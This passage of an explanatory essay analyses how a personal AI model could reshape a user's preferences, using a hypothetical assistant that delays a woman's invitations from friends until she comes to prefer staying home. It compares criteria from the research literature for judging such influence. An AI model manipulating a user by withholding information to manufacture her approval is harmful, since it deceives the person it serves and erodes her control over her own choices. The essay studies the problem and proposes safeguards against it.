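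So the stricter formula works better here than the description, but it depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is a rival assistant that would have changed Nora just as much, the gap is zero. The formula also compares average preferences, so it would miss a method equally likely to raise or lower her weight on friends by 0.2. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. They also mention requiring endorsement over a period instead of only at the end. That would help if the period began early enough, because Nora would have preferred the alternative during the first six months, until her two weights were equal.

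### What the safeguards prevent and cost

Each choice of whose preferences to go by prevents one kind of failure and allows another.

| Preferences used | Verdict on Nora's year | What this prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Reject | Winning approval by changing her | Holds her to wishes she may outgrow, and can push her towards a life she will dislike |
| Final | Accept | Ignoring what she has learned | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
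| Both | Reject | Changes that she condemns before or after | Blocks many good changes and may leave nothing to do |
| Those she would have had without the influence | Reject, if she would still have given friends more than half the weight | Crediting the system with approval it produced | Requires a guess about a life she did not lead, and accepts whatever else would have shaped her |

Carroll and colleagues offer a strict form of the third option, which requires that a person, in every cognitive state they could reach, rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which any alternative rated higher in some of these states is rated lower in others. The system may still influence people, but only in ways they would accept in every such state. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. That is reasonable for a system nobody needs,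 but a tutor or therapist who could never do anything an earlier or later self might object to would be of little use.

The fourth option is the most attractive for someone like Nora, whose preferences were reasonably sound before the assistant arrived. It is much less attractive for her aunt Elena. Without outside influence, Elena would have had the preferences her village gave her, and using them to judge an offer of money or schooling would ignore the village's own influence on her.

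A calculation with these weights cannot determine which of the four is right. Suppose Nora's friends were heavy drinkers and her quiet evenings were the first sober ones in years. The table of scores would be the same, yet many people would be glad that the assistant had delivered the invitations late. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that one can rewrite Bob's story so that the influence seems desirable, without changing the mathematics. To tell the two versions of Nora's year apart, one has to know what her friends were like and whether she had any say in how the assistant acted.

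Preferences about being changed can help with the second of these. Before the year began, Nora could have told the assistant that it may suggest a quiet evening but must pass on invitations when they arrive. If she wanted help to drink less, she could have asked it to hold some of them back. Her choice might still have been wrong, but the assistant could not have gained her approval by a method she had ruled out. The rule would need to be specific. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) recognizes that personal assistants risk manipulating users and locking in their values, and proposes safety limits that apply to every user. A general ban on lying would not have stopped the assistant from passing on invitations late.

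Someone other than the assistant's maker could also check the result, since the maker profits from a favourable answer. For a month, Nora could receive her friends' invitations directly, as soon as they sent them. If she began going out again, her liking for quiet evenings had depended partly on the delay. If she stayed at home, she might really have come to prefer it, or her friends might have stopped asking after a year of refusals.
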